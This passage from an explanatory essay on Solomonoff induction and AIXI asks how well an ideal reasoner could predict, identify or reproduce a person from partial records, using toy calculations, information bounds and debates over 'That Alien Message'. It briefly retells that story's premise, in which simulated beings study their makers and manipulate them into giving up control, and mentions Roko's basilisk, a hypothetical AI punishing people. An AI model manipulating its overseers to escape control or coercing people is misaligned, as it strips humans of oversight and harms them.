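# AIXI, Solomonoff Induction and the Inference of Agents from Partial Data

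## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and three questions about an agent

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published in 1964. It predicts the next observation in a sequence by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on this theory in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* to define AIXI, a theoretical agent. AIXI uses the same weighting to predict the results of its possible actions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out either calculation exactly, so researchers treat both as ideals that practical systems can approximate.

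The observations can be anything that can be written as a string of symbols, such as weather readings, share prices or a person's recorded behaviour. When they are behaviour, the theory bears on how much an ideal reasoner could learn about an agent's mind from a record of what the agent did. That depends on whether the reasoner has to forecast what the agent does next, work out what inside the agent produces the behaviour, or build something that could act in the agent's place. Solomonoff designed his mathematics for forecasting, and success at forecasting may not carry over to the other two tasks.

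### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff induction keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and gives more weight to the simpler ones. A hypothesis here is a program that prints the data, and the fewer bits the program has, the simpler it is. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents this as a way to reconcile Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations with the advice, attributed to William of Ockham, to keep only the simplest.

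Lengths only make sense relative to a language, so the construction starts by fixing a reference machine U. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Now let someone write a program for U at random, by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2 to the power of minus n. The universal prior M(x) is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with the string x:

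$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the star means that anything may follow x. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer print x if they lost any bits from the end. This avoids counting the same program repeatedly with useless padding.

Rathmanner and Hutter show that Solomonoff's preference for short programs need not be a separate assumption, because it also follows from treating all programs alike. Suppose that all programs of exactly L bits are equally likely, for some large L. A working program of n bits accounts for 2 to the power of L − n of these, because any bits can follow it without changing what it prints. Its share of the total is therefore 2 to the power of minus n, the same weight as before.

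Prediction is then a division. After the string x, the probability that the next symbol is b is

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

The denominator is the total weight of the programs that fit all the data so far, and the numerator is the weight of those that also print b next.

A toy case shows the whole procedure. Suppose that only four programs on some small machine print anything at all.

| Program | Length | Output | Prior weight |
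|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 for ever | 2 bits | 0000… | 8/32 |
| B: print 01 over and over | 3 bits | 0101… | 4/32 |
| C: print 0, then 1 for ever | 4 bits | 0111… | 2/32 |
| D: print 0, then 10 over and over | 5 bits | 0101… | 1/32 |

The first observed bit is 0. All four programs fit, so M(0) is 15/32. Program A prints another 0 next, while B, C and D print a 1, so the forecast is 8/15 for a 0 and 7/15 for a 1. If the second bit is 1, program A drops out, the remaining weight is 7/32, and the forecast for the third bit is 5/7 for a 0 (from B and D) and 2/7 for a 1 (from C). None of these forecasts requires choosing one program as the real one.

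Programs B and D work differently but print the same output forever, so the odds between them stay at four to one no matter how much data we observe.

A true universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some of them print x and then stop or run forever without printing more. The predicted probabilities of the possible next symbols can therefore add up to less than 1. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) interpret the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends after x in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

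### Kolmogorov complexity

The length of the shortest program that prints an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A thousand 9s have low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. A thousand random digits have a complexity of about as many bits as it takes to store them, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains them all. Since a program n bits longer than the shortest adds only 2 to the power of minus n as much to the sum, the shortest program dominates, and M(x) is roughly 2 to the power of minus K(x). On a logarithmic scale, the two differ by a term that grows no faster than the logarithm of the length of x (Hutter, 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*).

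Often a reasoner knows something already. Conditional complexity measures what is left to find out when some background information y comes free:

$$K(x \mid y) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(y, p) = x\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a long, complicated sequence that repeats. The shortest program that produces it from nothing must contain one full copy, but a program given a copy as background needs only a few instructions to find and repeat it. The same ought to hold for people. A full description of one person is presumably enormous, but a reasoner who already has a detailed account of human brains, languages and upbringing needs only a description of what sets this person apart. How long that description would be is an open empirical question.

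All these numbers depend on the choice of reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines, an object's complexity on the second exceeds its complexity on the first by at most a constant that is the same for every object. That constant is the length of an interpreter that lets the second machine run programs written for the first. People disagree about how reassuring this limit is when the record is short.

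Complexity also affects how quickly M learns. If a program generates a sequence of bits deterministically, M makes at most some multiple of K wrong predictions, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

People do not always do the same thing in the same circumstances, and a theory about deterministic programs might seem unfit for them. M covers random sources as well. Up to a constant factor it equals a weighted average over all computable probability distributions ν, together with certain semimeasures that come in for technical reasons:

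$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The weight of each distribution depends on the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A coin with a simple bias has a short description even though no short program prints the particular sequence of heads and tails it produces. Likewise, an agent that plays one of two moves at random can have a short description even though its moves can't be predicted with certainty.

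### AIXI

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, AIXI takes actions that affect what it sees next. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a numerical reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) suggests a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward can be sparse. In chess, it could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

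In cycle k of a life that lasts m cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a possible environment that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would output exactly this series of observations and rewards when given this series of actions. This sum is the universal prior, adapted to take actions as input. Part of the series has already happened, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that would have output something else for that part, which then contribute nothing to the sum.

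The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the end of life. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each maximum picks the best action given what the environment returned in earlier cycles. They must alternate in time order because a later action may depend on an earlier observation, much as a chess program considers moves and replies in turn. The "arg max" at the far left picks out the first action of the best plan. After the environment responds, AIXI repeats the calculation with the longer history.

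Suppose a room has two levers and there are only two candidate environments. In the first, whose program is 3 bits long, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the second, whose program is 5 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI pulls the left lever first. If it gets no reward, AIXI rules out the 3-bit program and pulls the right lever from then on.

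Once the machine U, the lifetime and the sets of possible actions and observations are fixed, the formula determines every action AIXI will take. A computer could only approach the answer, and there would be no way to tell when it had reached it.

AIXI learns only about its environment, in which other agents have no special place. Meulemans and colleagues combine the environment that several agents share with the policies of all but one of them to form a "personal environment" for the remaining agent. When AIXI plays chess against a human, each program q computes both the board and the opponent's replies. One program might contain something like a player who forms plans, while another might look up the replies in a huge table. A program's weight in the formula depends only on its length and whether it fits the history. AIXI's own policy is not part of the environments it considers, which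 causes problems when the opponent is trying to predict AIXI.

### Turning the viewpoint round

Hutter's earlier *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes the set-up in a way that makes it easy to switch between the agent's and the environment's points of view. It models them as two Turing machines joined by two tapes, so that each reads what the other writes. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read, which holds what Hutter calls its "secrets". He notes that the arrangement is symmetric except for the reward, which goes only to the agent because humans will be part of its environment and want to say what is good and bad for the agent, not the reverse.

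An observer can therefore sit on the environment's side and treat the agent as the unknown. What the observer wants to learn is the agent's policy, the rule that takes any history to the agent's next action, or to probabilities for it if the agent acts partly at random. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, set up such a learner. It watches a demonstrator, and its hypotheses are programs that compute policies, with prior weights that can again halve for each extra bit of length. Leaving aside some bookkeeping about who chose which action, the weight of a policy π after a history h is

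$$w(\pi \mid h) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Each time the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave the action, so a policy that ruled the action out gets a weight of zero. The learner has to explain only how the demonstrator responds to its inputs, not the inputs themselves.

In practice, the observer gets partial data, a finite record of some of the agent's inputs and outputs that does not determine the whole policy. For example, the record of a chess player, Anna, might consist of fifty games, all of which she played as White. At forty moves a game, that makes two thousand decisions.

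**Prediction** means giving accurate probabilities for Anna's moves in the games she actually plays. In her fifty-first game, again with White, the observer gives probabilities before each of her moves, sees what she plays, and continues from the actual position. Much of this is easy because her openings repeat and many positions have only one sensible move. An observer who already has the rules of chess and a strong chess program has little left to learn about Anna in particular.

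**Identification** means recovering the program, beliefs or goals behind Anna's moves. Suppose she avoids exchanging queens. She may believe that she outplays most opponents in complicated positions, or she may enjoy such positions whether or not she wins. Both explanations can fit all two thousand moves and give the same forecast for the next one. Other evidence might distinguish them, such as a game against someone Anna knows is better than she is in complicated positions. No such evidence exists for programs B and D in the toy case. Likewise, two players could use different internal steps to reach the same move in every possible position, and even a perfect forecaster with an endless record of their games could not tell them apart.

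Rathmanner and Hutter readily accept this. They write that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, effective decisions are what matter, and so only the predictions matter and not the models behind them. That view is reasonable for forecasting the weather, but somebody who hopes to recover a mind from its traces wants the model itself.

**Reproduction** means building a system that acts as Anna would, including in situations absent from the record, such as games where she plays Black. If two policies agree on every position with White and differ only with Black, each of Anna's recorded moves multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds between the policies never change. If the second policy's program is ten bits longer than the first's, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first, however many games she plays with White. The expectation about how she plays Black therefore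 comes from the prior, and games with White can't test it. It may well be sensible, since a player with one style for both colours is simpler to describe than a player with two.

Reproduction has a second difficulty, which arises even in familiar positions. After an error, the forecaster resumes from Anna's real position, but a substitute must continue from the position its own move produced. Cohen and colleagues start from this problem, that a single mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events. Suppose Anna has one definite move in each position, and the substitute finds it 98 times in 100. That record would look superb for a forecaster, but the substitute would get through a forty-move game without a deviation less than half the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). After the first deviation, it may be in positions that Anna would never have reached.

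Fully identifying an agent would make it possible to reproduce and predict her. An observer with Anna's complete program and enough computing power could reproduce her by running it in any situation, and a faithful reproduction would also predict her. Partial identification helps much less, because an observer who knows that Anna wants to win still does not know which winning moves she will find. Reproducing Anna does not identify her either, since a chess engine tuned to choose her move in every position could do so by steps that have nothing in common with hers. In machine learning research, Cohen and colleagues likewise treat imitation of a demonstrator's actions as a separate field from attempts to infer the demonstrator's goals and pursue them.

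Some writers make ambitious claims about minds that go beyond prediction. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, expects a future superintelligent AI to reconstruct a model of a past person's personality from informational traces. *Sideloading* describes this task as computing "the mind structure of the person based on his outputs". *I dream of AIXI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that any intelligence near AIXI's limits will run simulations with conscious beings inside them, whatever its goals. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, precisely specified a goal for an AI system. The specification relies on defining a person mathematically from recorded data, but he did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Other writers claim that an ideal reasoner would need very little data.

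## Thought experiments about inferring much from little data

The best-known claim that a mind could learn a great deal from very little data comes from a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as smart as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars are at very different distances, yet the light from the changes reaches Earth at regular intervals. People treat the changes as a string of bits, and most of the world's scientists start studying it.

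### A message from the stars

The bits soon show a pattern. They fall into groups of 32, and each group closely resembles the next. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence begins to roughly repeat itself, as it would if the groups were cells in a grid 512 cells wide. The grid looks like a picture, except that cells resemble their neighbours in the same row more than those in the next row, which would be odd in a flat image. The stars stop changing after a month and a half, when the message has 4,194,304 bits, enough for 256 rows.

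Scientists spend the next ten years on this one grid. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show talented students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224. Two theories survive, one that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and another that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed local rule. When a second grid arrives, 128 bits of it are enough to decide between them. The objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, and none of the leading automaton theories predicted anything like it. The third grid contains information about acceleration and leads to a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

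The humans turn out to live in a computer simulation, and the grids are frames of video from the world of its makers. After watching the frames for thousands of years, the humans work out how the makers probably evolved and how they think, and then manipulate them into giving up control. Understanding the makers' minds takes far more than three frames, and the humans learn much of the makers' psychology by exchanging messages with them.

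Yudkowsky, who later founded the forum LessWrong, draws his lesson from the early frames. He imagines connecting a webcam to a "Bayesian superintelligence", a reasoner far beyond human ability that revises its probabilities with each observation. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, it would have thought of general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics but still "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might need only one frame if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

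Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction only as the theoretical limit, which he thinks even his fictional scientists don't begin to approach. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity carries no information about it. But he objects to concluding that the limit must be low just because it exists.

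### Three frames of a falling apple

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, wrote a long reply to the webcam claim. He grants that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a lot. If an apple rotates slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points at its edge, and some patterns vanish at one side while others appear at the opposite side. A clever reasoner could conclude that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame lets it consider acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because once the reasoner knows that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 21 contains almost nothing that was not in the first 20.

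None of this suggests Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Newton's law says that masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. titotal estimates the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart at a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to suppose there is an object out of view some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. The inverse-square form is just as hard to see, because the Earth's gravity changes by about three parts in ten million over a drop of one metre near the ground.

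Several simpler explanations fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in a spaceship accelerating upwards. (The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein arrived at general relativity partly by noticing that nobody inside such a ship could distinguish its acceleration from gravity.) General relativity differs from Newton's theory in effects such as a drift of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers needed telescopes and long records to find.

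The universal prior makes it possible to separate a weak reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that the reasoner would consider general relativity, from a strong one, that the frames would make the theory likely. Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight before any data arrive, so an ideal reasoner considers general relativity from the start, though the weight may be tiny. Suppose that a program based on general relativity is 200 bits longer than one based on constant downward acceleration, and that both predict the frames equally well. The odds against the longer program are then 2^200 to 1, and more frames of the same kind don't change them. A physical reasoner can't list every program, so thinking of general relativity at all would be a real achievement, and Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would do this. titotal attacks the strong reading, and his case against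 it is good.

Among the readers who responded to titotal's post on LessWrong, one questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's, since Einstein's equations are very short for someone who already knows the geometry they use, and a law that is hard to simulate may still be easy to state. titotal replied that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, because one line setting a constant downward force would produce the same frames.

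A real photograph contains much more information than the path of an apple. An uncompressed image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up about 22 million bits. One reader estimated that a program for general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, so by a simple count the image has far more bits than the program. In an earlier dispute over the same claim, another LessWrong user described how the decoding might work. Near-repetitions in the data reveal the width of the image and the three colour channels. A program that traces light rays through a three-dimensional scene then describes the image in fewer bits than one that paints flat shapes. Coloured fringes at the edges of objects carry information about the lens and the nature of light, and the balance of colours might suggest the law that relates the colour of a hot body to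 its temperature.

Someone with experience of unfamiliar file formats objected that finding structure in data does not reveal what the data means. An analyst looking at a megabyte of readings from a machine may notice that a slowly changing four-byte number starts every twenty bytes. The analyst can use this to compress the file without knowing whether the number is a temperature or a pressure. People who decode such files usually make more progress by feeding known values into the software and seeing what changes, which an observer with only a webcam feed cannot do. An ordinary camera also discards most of the evidence about light, since it records three totals for each pixel instead of a spectrum.

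Another reader pointed out that AIXI would also have to infer that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size and that the planet has apples. These details take far more bits to specify than the laws of physics do, so AIXI could favor a program with the wrong physics and a simpler account of the camera. A defender of the claim guessed that a megabyte would cover the details, which would still fit within a frame or two, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure this.

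titotal ended by revealing that the apple and the grass in his illustrations were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that became confident of general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about what produced them. One reader answered that somebody must have made the pictures, and that the reasoner could ask what kind of universe contains beings who make pictures of apples. This is a fair point, but such a reasoner would be relying mostly on its prior expectations about universes and very little on the apple.

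### All possible people

Physics is a favourable case for learning much from little because its laws are short and apply everywhere, unlike a person's memories and habits. Some writers still expect powerful reasoners to recreate people. Among them, Jacob Cannell's *Dreams of AIXI* (2010), also titled *I dream of AIXI*, makes the most direct appeal to universal induction.

Cannell starts from AIXI's search through all the programs that fit the data. He thinks that running a program for a universe like ours creates that universe, including its inhabitants. He expects computing power to keep growing exponentially and future intelligences to approach AIXI's limits. Because he regards simulation as the core of intelligence, he thinks they will run such simulations whatever their goals, and he concludes that we almost certainly live in one. In the comments on the essay, he added that these intelligences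 "will create beings like us" if they want to understand our period deeply. He estimated that one human mind holds about 10^15 bits of information, stored in the connections between brain cells.

One commenter objected that the universe is much too small for this. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so a search through all of them would use up every available resource long before it reached a program long enough to describe a detailed universe. Cannell conceded that no future intelligence would run AIXI itself, and that predicting perfectly how a physical system will evolve requires building the system. He expects good approximations instead. But an approximation built for prediction can leave out whatever doesn't affect the prediction, which may include most of the details of a person's inner life.

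Even with unlimited computing power, creating beings like us would not be enough to recover a particular one of us. Yudkowsky notes in his story that Solomonoff induction, taken literally, would create all possible computable sentient beings. Anna, the chess player, would be among them, just as her diary would be in a library of all possible books, but a reader would need to know what the diary says to find it. Anders Sandberg (2012), in *How many persons can there be*, suggests that arbitrarily powerful beings might find it simpler to simulate all possible past humans than to reconstruct particular ones. Someone who wanted to talk to Anna would still need to know which simulation was her.

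### Rebuilding one person from records

Proposals to recover a particular person start from records. Steinhart (2007) describes a "ghost" with two parts. The diary is a database of facts about someone's life, arranged by time, and the animator is an AI program that uses it to reconstruct the person's point of view and psychology. Turchin calls his version indirect mind uploading because a future AI would work from writing, recordings, DNA and other people's memories rather than a brain scan.

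Turchin borrows one idea from the theory behind Solomonoff induction. He compares a person to an unknown function and the records of that person to its output. Given 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, most people will say the function squares its input. Other functions produce the same five numbers and continue with, say, 156 instead of 36, but they are more complicated. According to Turchin, full reconstruction is possible if the function has a shorter description than its output, if it is simpler than every other function that fits, and if somebody has enough computing power to find it. He says human minds do not meet these conditions. He allows 10^16 bytes for a description of the brain's connections and about 2 × 10^12 bytes for everything a person does in 70 years, which is 5,000 times less. He writes that this probably rules out recovering all of a brain's connections from behaviour.

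He therefore lowers the target to a reconstruction that behaves like the original to within some margin, since people lose brain cells and forget most of each day without becoming someone else. His strict standard requires a copy to differ from the original by less than a person changes in one night's sleep, which he puts at 99.9 per cent similarity of behaviour. He expects reconstruction from records to meet only a milder standard, which allows a difference as large as the loss of a year's memories. In the terms used for Anna, he gives up identification and aims for approximate reproduction. He relies for this on the expected abilities of a future AI, not on any theorem about the universal prior.

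The same expectation is a premise of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010, about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. LessWrong's own account treats it as a problem in decision theory and does not examine how the AI would punish people who had died. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* (2021) says that the AI would punish a simulation of the person, and that an accurate simulation would need an enormous amount of data that no longer exists and that nobody could recover "without reversing entropy".

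A burnt letter illustrates the objection. The pattern of the ink affected the smoke, heat and light from the fire, so in a sense the words left traces. To read them, someone would have to measure the motions of a vast number of molecules and work backwards, and some of the light has left the Earth for good. No amount of intelligence can replace those measurements. The objection is strong for people who left few records, but weaker for those who left a large archive, since that archive still exists. For them, the difficulty is whether it holds enough information.

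### Counting the bits

Two facts about information are enough for a rough test of all these claims. The first is the halving limit that Yudkowsky mentions. If several hypotheses are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half, so n bits of data can separate at most 2^n of them. A lucky answer can rule out more than half. If only one candidate in 1,024 would answer yes, a yes rules out nearly all the others. But a yes is unlikely, so the question provides only about 0.01 bits on average.

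The other fact is that processing adds no information about the source. Suppose a person's mind shapes a record of n bits, and a reasoner computes a reconstruction from that record. Writing I(A; B) for the information that B carries about A, we have

$$I(\text{person};\,\text{reconstruction}) \;\le\; I(\text{person};\,\text{record}) \;\le\; n$$

Mathematicians call the first step the data-processing inequality. It holds for any method and any amount of computing power. A superintelligence can find information in the record that everyone else has missed, but only if the record contains it. This limit doesn't apply to what the superintelligence knows from other sources.

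Just over eight billion people are alive, so it takes only 33 bits to pick one out of a complete list. Sandberg gets the same number from personality traits. Scoring everyone on the five standard ones to the nearest per cent would allow 10^10 possible results, or about 33 bits. He does not think that these scores describe a person, because people with identical scores can differ in language, culture, politics and experience.

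Estimates of how much information a mind contains are much higher when they are based on the brain's structure than when they are based on memory tests. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember, using experiments in which they memorised words and images and later tried to recall them. Turchin reports his estimate as about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Sandberg counts 10^15 synapses, the connections between brain cells, which would hold 10^15 bits at one bit each. Recording which cells are connected takes about 2.3 × 10^16 bits. This falls only to about 2 × 10^16 bits if two brains count as the same person when 90 per cent of their connections match.

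Written English carries about one bit of information per character, because much of each word is predictable from what comes before. A lifetime of text can therefore be easily compared with the two estimates. Turchin mentions some extreme cases: the 108 books Isaac Asimov had published by age 49, a 35-million-word diary that R. Shields updated every five minutes for decades, and an imaginary person who writes 20 pages a day for 70 years.

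| Record | Information | Share of Landauer's 10^9 bits | Share of 10^15 synaptic bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's books to age 49 | 4.5 × 10^7 bits | 4.5% | 1 part in 22 million |
| Shields's diary | 1.8 × 10^8 bits | 18% | 1 part in 5.6 million |
| 20 pages a day for 70 years | 10^9 bits | 100% | 1 part in a million |

Suppose that every possible set of memories is equally likely and that every bit of Shields's diary reveals something new about his memories. The diary would still leave 820 million bits of his memory undetermined, so 2^820,000,000 sets of memories would remain possible. Only the imaginary writer produces as many bits as Landauer's estimate, and most of those bits would describe a life spent writing.

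No text comes close to containing as much information as the synapses. Sandberg also considers everything a person does, including every muscle movement. If all of this revealed 10,000 bits a second, an observer would need 63,377 years to reach 2 × 10^16 bits. He adds that even this rate is too generous, because only new and relevant bits count, and someone who notices one of his verbal tics for the second time learns very little from it.

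These numbers are enough to answer the question for an exact copy of a brain, but not for Turchin's lower target, because nobody knows how many of the synaptic bits affect who someone is. Turchin compares the mind to a program and the brain to its carrier. We can't work out how many letters are in a document by counting the atoms in the flash drive that stores it. Sandberg, however, doubts that Landauer's figure is high enough, since it seems to cover what people consciously learn and not everything that makes them who they are. The true number could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates.

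### What general knowledge supplies

Some candidates are more likely than others, although the count so far has treated them all the same. A reasoner who already knows about human beings in general needs only as many more bits as the person's conditional complexity. In Sandberg's example from genetics, a human genome contains about 1.5 gigabytes of information, but describing how one person's genome differs from a standard one takes perhaps 20 megabytes. Opinions and habits also come in clusters, so one fact about a person changes the probability of many others.

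Turchin builds his proposal on this. He sorts facts about a person into common, unique and random ones. Future AI will already know the common facts, such as that people sleep and have parents, and the random ones don't matter. Only the unique facts need recording, and each good one cuts down the set of possible minds. He allows about a gigabyte for a person's whole memory, more than Landauer does, and assumes that most of it is junk. The unique and valuable part might then take up about 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, which is less than half of what Shields's diary contains.

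Whether the diary is far too short or more than sufficient depends almost entirely on what one decides a copy must preserve. The figure of 10 megabytes is a guess, and a suspicious one, because it matches the amount that Turchin thinks a person could write in 100 days of self-description. Experiments with copies built from records can test how well so little data can reproduce a person, at least for the kinds of behaviour the experimenters measure.

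Even if there are enough bits, they may not be the right ones. Shields could have written millions of words about his meals without revealing how he would behave in a war. Turchin notes that some traces, such as handwriting, identify a person without showing how to rebuild anything. An expert can recognise Anna's handwriting, but nobody could work out from it the skill in her brain and hand that produces it. Turchin compares such traces to a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can check against the original data but nobody can turn back into that data. He hopes a superintelligence could reverse the process for people, perhaps by simulating whole worlds. That would work only if few different minds would have left the same trace.

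General knowledge can remove much of the uncertainty about a person and still leave a great deal. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no facts about Anna appear in no record, such as whether she would forgive a certain friend or whether she once stole something. A reasoner with no knowledge of people lacks 100 bits of information. If general knowledge and the rest of her record let it guess each fact with 90 per cent confidence, independently of the others, it lacks only about 47 bits. But 47 bits still correspond to more than a hundred trillion combinations. The reasoner's best guess has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 of being right about all 100 facts, and on average it is wrong about ten of them.

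The reasoner still succeeds at prediction, since its probabilities are accurate and it will be right nine times out of ten. But someone who wants to build Anna has to choose one candidate from this spread, and the record gives no basis for choosing.

People who hope to reconstruct the dead from surviving traces often acknowledge that some information is lost. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, imagine a simulation of human history that a future AI adjusts until it agrees with every surviving trace. They expect it to work well for people who died recently and worse for earlier generations, because uncertainty grows exponentially as data decay. Where no trace survives, they would fill the gaps at random. If all that survives of a man's name is "John S—", and he was either Smith or Simpson, the AI would choose by tossing a quantum coin. Perry,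 in *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, also accepts that some historical information is gone and proposes "informed guesswork".

Both proposals then turn to parallel worlds. If every possible person exists in some universe, then whoever the AI creates will match somebody who really lived, and another AI elsewhere may happen to create the person we lost. Even if this is true, the AI in our world still does not know whether it has made Smith or Simpson, and his widow would care which. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish immortality for oneself, which random creation might provide in one world or another, from immortality for others, which requires that relatives recognise the person who comes back.

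Data taken directly from the brain would narrow the spread much faster than text. Sandberg concludes that people who want to come back should preserve their brains, and Christiano's definition of a person also starts from brain data rather than the person's writing.

### What a copied observer should expect

Suppose somebody has recorded Anna's brain completely and is about to start a digital copy. What should Anna expect to experience next? In *Algorithmic Idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller approaches such questions using algorithmic probability, the idea behind the universal prior. One of his examples is the philosopher Derek Parfit's puzzle about a machine that scans a traveller and builds a duplicate somewhere else. A traveller who knew every physical fact about both bodies could still wonder which place they were about to see.

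Müller thinks such puzzles are hard because people approach them from outside, first describing the world and then looking for the observer in it. His framework, algorithmic idealism, starts with the observer. It rests on two postulates in the language of algorithmic information theory, and he allows for several ways of making them mathematically precise. Roughly, in the notation of the universal prior, if the string x encodes everything about the observer at this moment and b is a possible next experience, then M(b | x) measures how strongly the observer should expect b.

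The number of copies does not appear in this expression. This matters in another of Müller's examples, the Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance from randomly moving matter, complete with false memories, and falls apart almost at once. In some cosmological theories, such brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones, so an observer who simply counted brains would expect to be one of them and to dissolve within moments. Müller argues that one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, because orderly experience that continues in an orderly way generally has a shorter program than orderly experience that suddenly turns into noise. If the same reasoning holds for digital copies, starting a thousand copies of Anna in a blue room and one in a red room need not make her a thousand times more confident of seeing blue.

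These conclusions depend on the postulates, because Solomonoff's theory does not imply that an observer's future follows the universal prior. Someone who thinks that Anna's experiences end with her body will not accept x as a description of her. Müller's question also requires a definite x. But when the copy is made from a diary and a few thousand chess moves, many strings fit the record equally well, and they may lead to different expectations.

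## What the convergence theorems prove about predicting an agent

The limit on what a record can reveal about a person doesn't settle how well an ideal reasoner could predict their next action, because prediction may need much less information than reconstructing the person. Mathematicians have proved many results about how well Solomonoff induction predicts, and most of them build on a basic proof that takes only a few lines.

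### The cost of not knowing the source

Log loss is a common way to score a forecaster. A forecaster that gave probability q to the symbol that then appeared loses −log₂ q bits. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

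Now take any mixture ξ, meaning a weighted average of sources in which each source ν has a weight w(ν):

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

No term in this sum is negative. Leaving out every term except the one for a particular source μ can therefore only make the total smaller:

$$\xi(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) \;-\; \log_2 w(\mu)$$

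The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is μ's. The difference between them, called the mixture's regret, is therefore at most −log₂ w(μ) bits, however long the sequence is. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) emphasises that the bound holds on every sequence, because the proof assumes nothing about where x came from.

To check the bound on the toy case with four programs, suppose the sequence is 0101 and so on. Program B predicts it perfectly and has a weight of 1/8, so the mixture should lose at most 3 bits. The mixture gave the first three bits probabilities of 15/32, 7/15 and 5/7, for losses of 1.09, 1.10 and 0.49 bits, and it predicts every later bit with certainty. The total loss is 2.68 bits, which is below 3 because program D predicts the same sequence and adds its own weight.

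The universal prior gives μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so M loses at most K(μ) bits more than μ, up to a constant that depends on the reference machine.

### Solomonoff's error bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on how far M's probabilities can be from the true ones. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, derives it from the regret bound. He first removes the shortfall in M by rescaling, so that the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to 1:

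$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

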